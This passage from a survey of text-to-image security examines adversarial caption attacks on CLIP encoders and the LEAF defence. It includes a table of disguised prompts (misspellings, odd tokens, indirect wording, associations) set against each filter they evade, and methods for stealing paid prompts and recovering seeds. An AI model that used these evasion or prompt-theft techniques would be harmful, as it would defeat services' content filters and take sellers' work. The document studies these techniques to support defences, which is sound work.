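The next table shows the effect on images from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with two CLIP text encoders. An attacker changes the caption so that the resulting image fits the original caption as poorly as possible, and the score measures how well it still fits.

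| Characters changed | Original encoders | Encoders trained with LEAF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

Changing two characters in a caption lowers the score by 7.3 points with the original encoders and by 4.7 with the LEAF encoders. LEAF prevents about a third of the drop and barely lowers the score on unaltered captions.

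These attacks are the reverse of a collision. For collisions, the benefit depends on where the service uses the new encoder. In the image generator, it should make "a whtie baot on a lkae" produce a white boat more reliably, which helps honest users who spell poorly but also helps attackers who disguise their prompts. In the filter, it should help detect that the misspelled prompt describes a boat. Training only the generator's encoder could therefore make disguised prompts work better, so the service should train the filter's encoder first.

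The test most like a filter used captions to find photographs. The original encoder ranked the right photograph first for 49.1% of the captions, and for 30.7% after an attacker had changed two characters. The encoders trained against attacks scored 48.7% on the original captions and 40.2% on the changed ones.

As a side effect, a leaked embedding from the new encoder would reveal more of the prompt. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, they recovered 46.4% of the words with the new encoder and 34.4% with the old one.

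Liu and colleagues suggested another form of training, in which the whole text-to-image model learns from altered prompts paired with the original images. They expected this to be difficult for models with hundreds of millions of training images, and did not test it. LEAF avoids most of that difficulty by changing only the encoder. But because swapping a word often changes the meaning, LEAF trains only on changed characters, and so offers no protection against "cassavas".

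### Fluent prompts

Most of the text defences fail against a fluent prompt, because it has no spelling errors, has low perplexity and keeps its meaning when a language model rewrites it. The following table gives predicted, not measured, results for four kinds of prompt, assuming a service meant to block images of horses, lizards, clocks and wet streets.

| Defence | Misspelled: "a hoesse is standing on gra ss" | Unconnected tokens: "Louisiana argonhilton deta" | Indirect: "a timepiece high on a stone spire" | Association: loneliness in a city, which PixArt draws with wet streets |
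|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Spelling correction, then the list | Catches it | Misses it, or flags the odd words | Misses it | Misses it |
| Perplexity check | Often misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rewriting, then the list | Catches it | Probably breaks the prompt | Catches it only if the rewriter writes "clock" | Misses it |
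| Language model as text filter | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Check on the image | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |

A language model can work out that a timepiece on a spire is a clock, but it can't work out that PixArt will add rain to a prompt about loneliness, because nothing in the prompt implies rain. Only someone who has studied PixArt's images would know to expect it. For prompts like this, the service has to check the image, and how well that works depends on how good its image checker is.

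### Prompt theft

People who sell prompts have a different problem, since they publish the images and keep the text secret. On markets such as PromptBase, buyers look at sample images, pay for the prompt behind them and then replace its subject with their own. Someone who can find another prompt that works as well doesn't need to buy the original. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the top 50 sellers on PromptBase sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months of 2022 for roughly $186,500, or about $4 each.

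*Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023) was the first large study of prompt stealing. It collected 250,000 prompt-image pairs from the gallery Lexica and introduced PromptStealer, which uses one model to identify an image's subject and another to predict its style terms (modifiers).

A later program, EvoStealer, added a search. To test it, Wu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Text-to-Image Models to Prompt Template Stealing*, put nine subjects into each of 50 free templates from two prompt markets and generated 450 images with DALL·E 3. EvoStealer receives five of the nine images for each template. The other four show different subjects and are used to test whether the stolen template reproduces the style with those subjects.

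EvoStealer adapts a method called differential evolution, which normally works on lists of numbers. To make a new candidate, it adds a scaled difference between two candidates to a third:

new candidate = x₁ + F × (x₂ − x₃)

Here F sets the size of the change. EvoStealer uses a vision-language model to do the equivalent with words. The model finds the style terms that differ between two candidate templates, alters them using one of the sample images as a reference, and adds the result to a third template. It then crosses the new template with a fourth, and the offspring keeps everything the two have in common. This favours features that all the samples share. If only one picture has a golden sun, the sun probably isn't part of the template.

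Half of the fitness score measures how similar the sample images are to the template's text with each image's subject filled in. The other half compares one newly generated image with its sample. A run has only five candidates and five generations.

On the images with new subjects, three human judges rated EvoStealer's style similarity at 4.60 out of 5 for easy templates and 4.48 for hard ones. The best rival, CLIP Interrogator, scored 3.80 and 3.74, but it builds a prompt from a single image, which put it at a disadvantage in a test of templates. For hard templates, EvoStealer led by 10.7 points on the average of five automatic scores, but by only 4.8 points on DINO, which its search didn't optimise. The human ratings still suggest that most of the stolen templates would satisfy a buyer.

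The whole process cost $1.70 per template, compared with market prices of $3 to $9. Leaving out the image comparison lowered the average score only from 77.0 to 75.7 and removed most of the need to generate images during the search.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested their attack on prompts that were for sale, with the consent of the sellers and markets. Their program, Prometheus, generates up to 400 captions for one sample image and extracts phrases that describe objects and positions. It combines these with a fixed list of style terms and ranks them with CLIP. It then adds one term at a time to the prompt, generates an image with a model on the searcher's computer, and keeps the term if the image gets closer to the sample. A run takes about two minutes and sends no queries to the service that made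 the sample.

Zhao and colleagues count a theft as successful if a sentence encoder gives the stolen and original prompts a similarity above 0.8. Prometheus succeeded on 62.5% of 24 prompts, compared with 37.5% for the best earlier method. With so few prompts, the true rate for Prometheus could be anywhere from about 41% to 81%.

### Protecting a prompt that is for sale

Wu and colleagues advise sellers to show only two to four sample images. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this would help against weaker methods but not much against their own, Prometheus. They compared prompts stolen from one image with prompts that combined several images in the same style, testing both with new subjects. Prometheus succeeded 70.8% of the time with one image and 79.2% with several. For CLIP Interrogator, the rates were 22.9% and 72.9%.

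Changing the image gives little protection unless the change is obvious. Random noise reduced the success of Prometheus from 62.5% to 58.3%, and a visible text watermark reduced it to 41.7%, but a watermark also spoils the picture meant to attract buyers. Zhao and colleagues then designed an almost invisible change that causes errors in the captioning and matching models inside Prometheus, and success fell to 27.8%. When the thief switched to a different captioning model, success rose to 67.9%, slightly higher than with no protection. Noise and watermarks also barely affected *PROMPTMINER*, which uses a different search.

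### A working prompt need not be the original

Many prompts lead to similar pictures, so a search that compares pictures won't necessarily find the seller's text. *PROMPTMINER* measured both image and text similarity on prompts from Lexica. Across four text-to-image models, its images had a CLIP similarity to the targets of 0.875 to 0.921, while the text similarity was only 0.563 to 0.629. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PromptStealer's prompts had the same text similarity as PROMPTMINER's, 0.563, but their images scored 0.762 instead of 0.875. Text similarity is therefore a poor guide to how well a stolen prompt works.

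The success rate that Zhao and colleagues report may understate the commercial threat, because some prompts that fail their text test could still produce the style a buyer wants. A seller who keeps a prompt secret can hide a name or a private detail that doesn't show in the picture, but secrecy can't protect the picture's look, which is what buyers pay for.

The same fact limits attempts to trace an image back to its prompt. *PROMPTMINER* lists tracing an image's origin as one of the beneficial uses of prompt recovery. A recovered prompt can show that a certain model is able to make such an image, but not what the user typed, because very different prompts might have worked equally well. A prompt found by a search is therefore not evidence of the words or intentions of someone accused of requesting the image.

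Knowing the seed can make the evidence much stronger. With the right model, settings, seed and prompt, one can reproduce an image almost pixel for pixel, and an unrelated prompt is very unlikely to do that. Mächtle and colleagues found that many popular programs start from one of at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) noise patterns. A finished image keeps traces of its starting noise, so their program compares the image with the noise from every possible seed and picks the closest match. In a study of images from the sharing site CivitAI, they estimate that this recovers about 95% of the seeds, at 140 minutes each.

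Knowing the seed also helps prompt thieves. Mächtle and colleagues changed either the seed or one style term in 1,000 prompts. The median CLIP distance from the original image was 0.19 after changing the seed and 0.12 after changing the style term, so knowing the seed removes a large source of error from the search. With the seed, their genetic search produced images 8–11% closer to the original than earlier methods did, as measured by LPIPS. They argue that such searches don't work reliably without the seed. That seems too strong, since EvoStealer did well without any seeds, probably because it looks for what five images have in common.

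A simple remedy is to draw the noise from 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, which would raise the search time from 140 minutes to about a million years on the same equipment. Developers would have to replace the random-number generator that many of these programs use on ordinary processors, because it uses only the first 32 bits of the seed, however long the seed is. Images that are already public would stay exposed. The change would also remove the best way to confirm a prompt from the image alone, so a service that may later need to prove which prompt produced an image should record the prompt when it generates the image.
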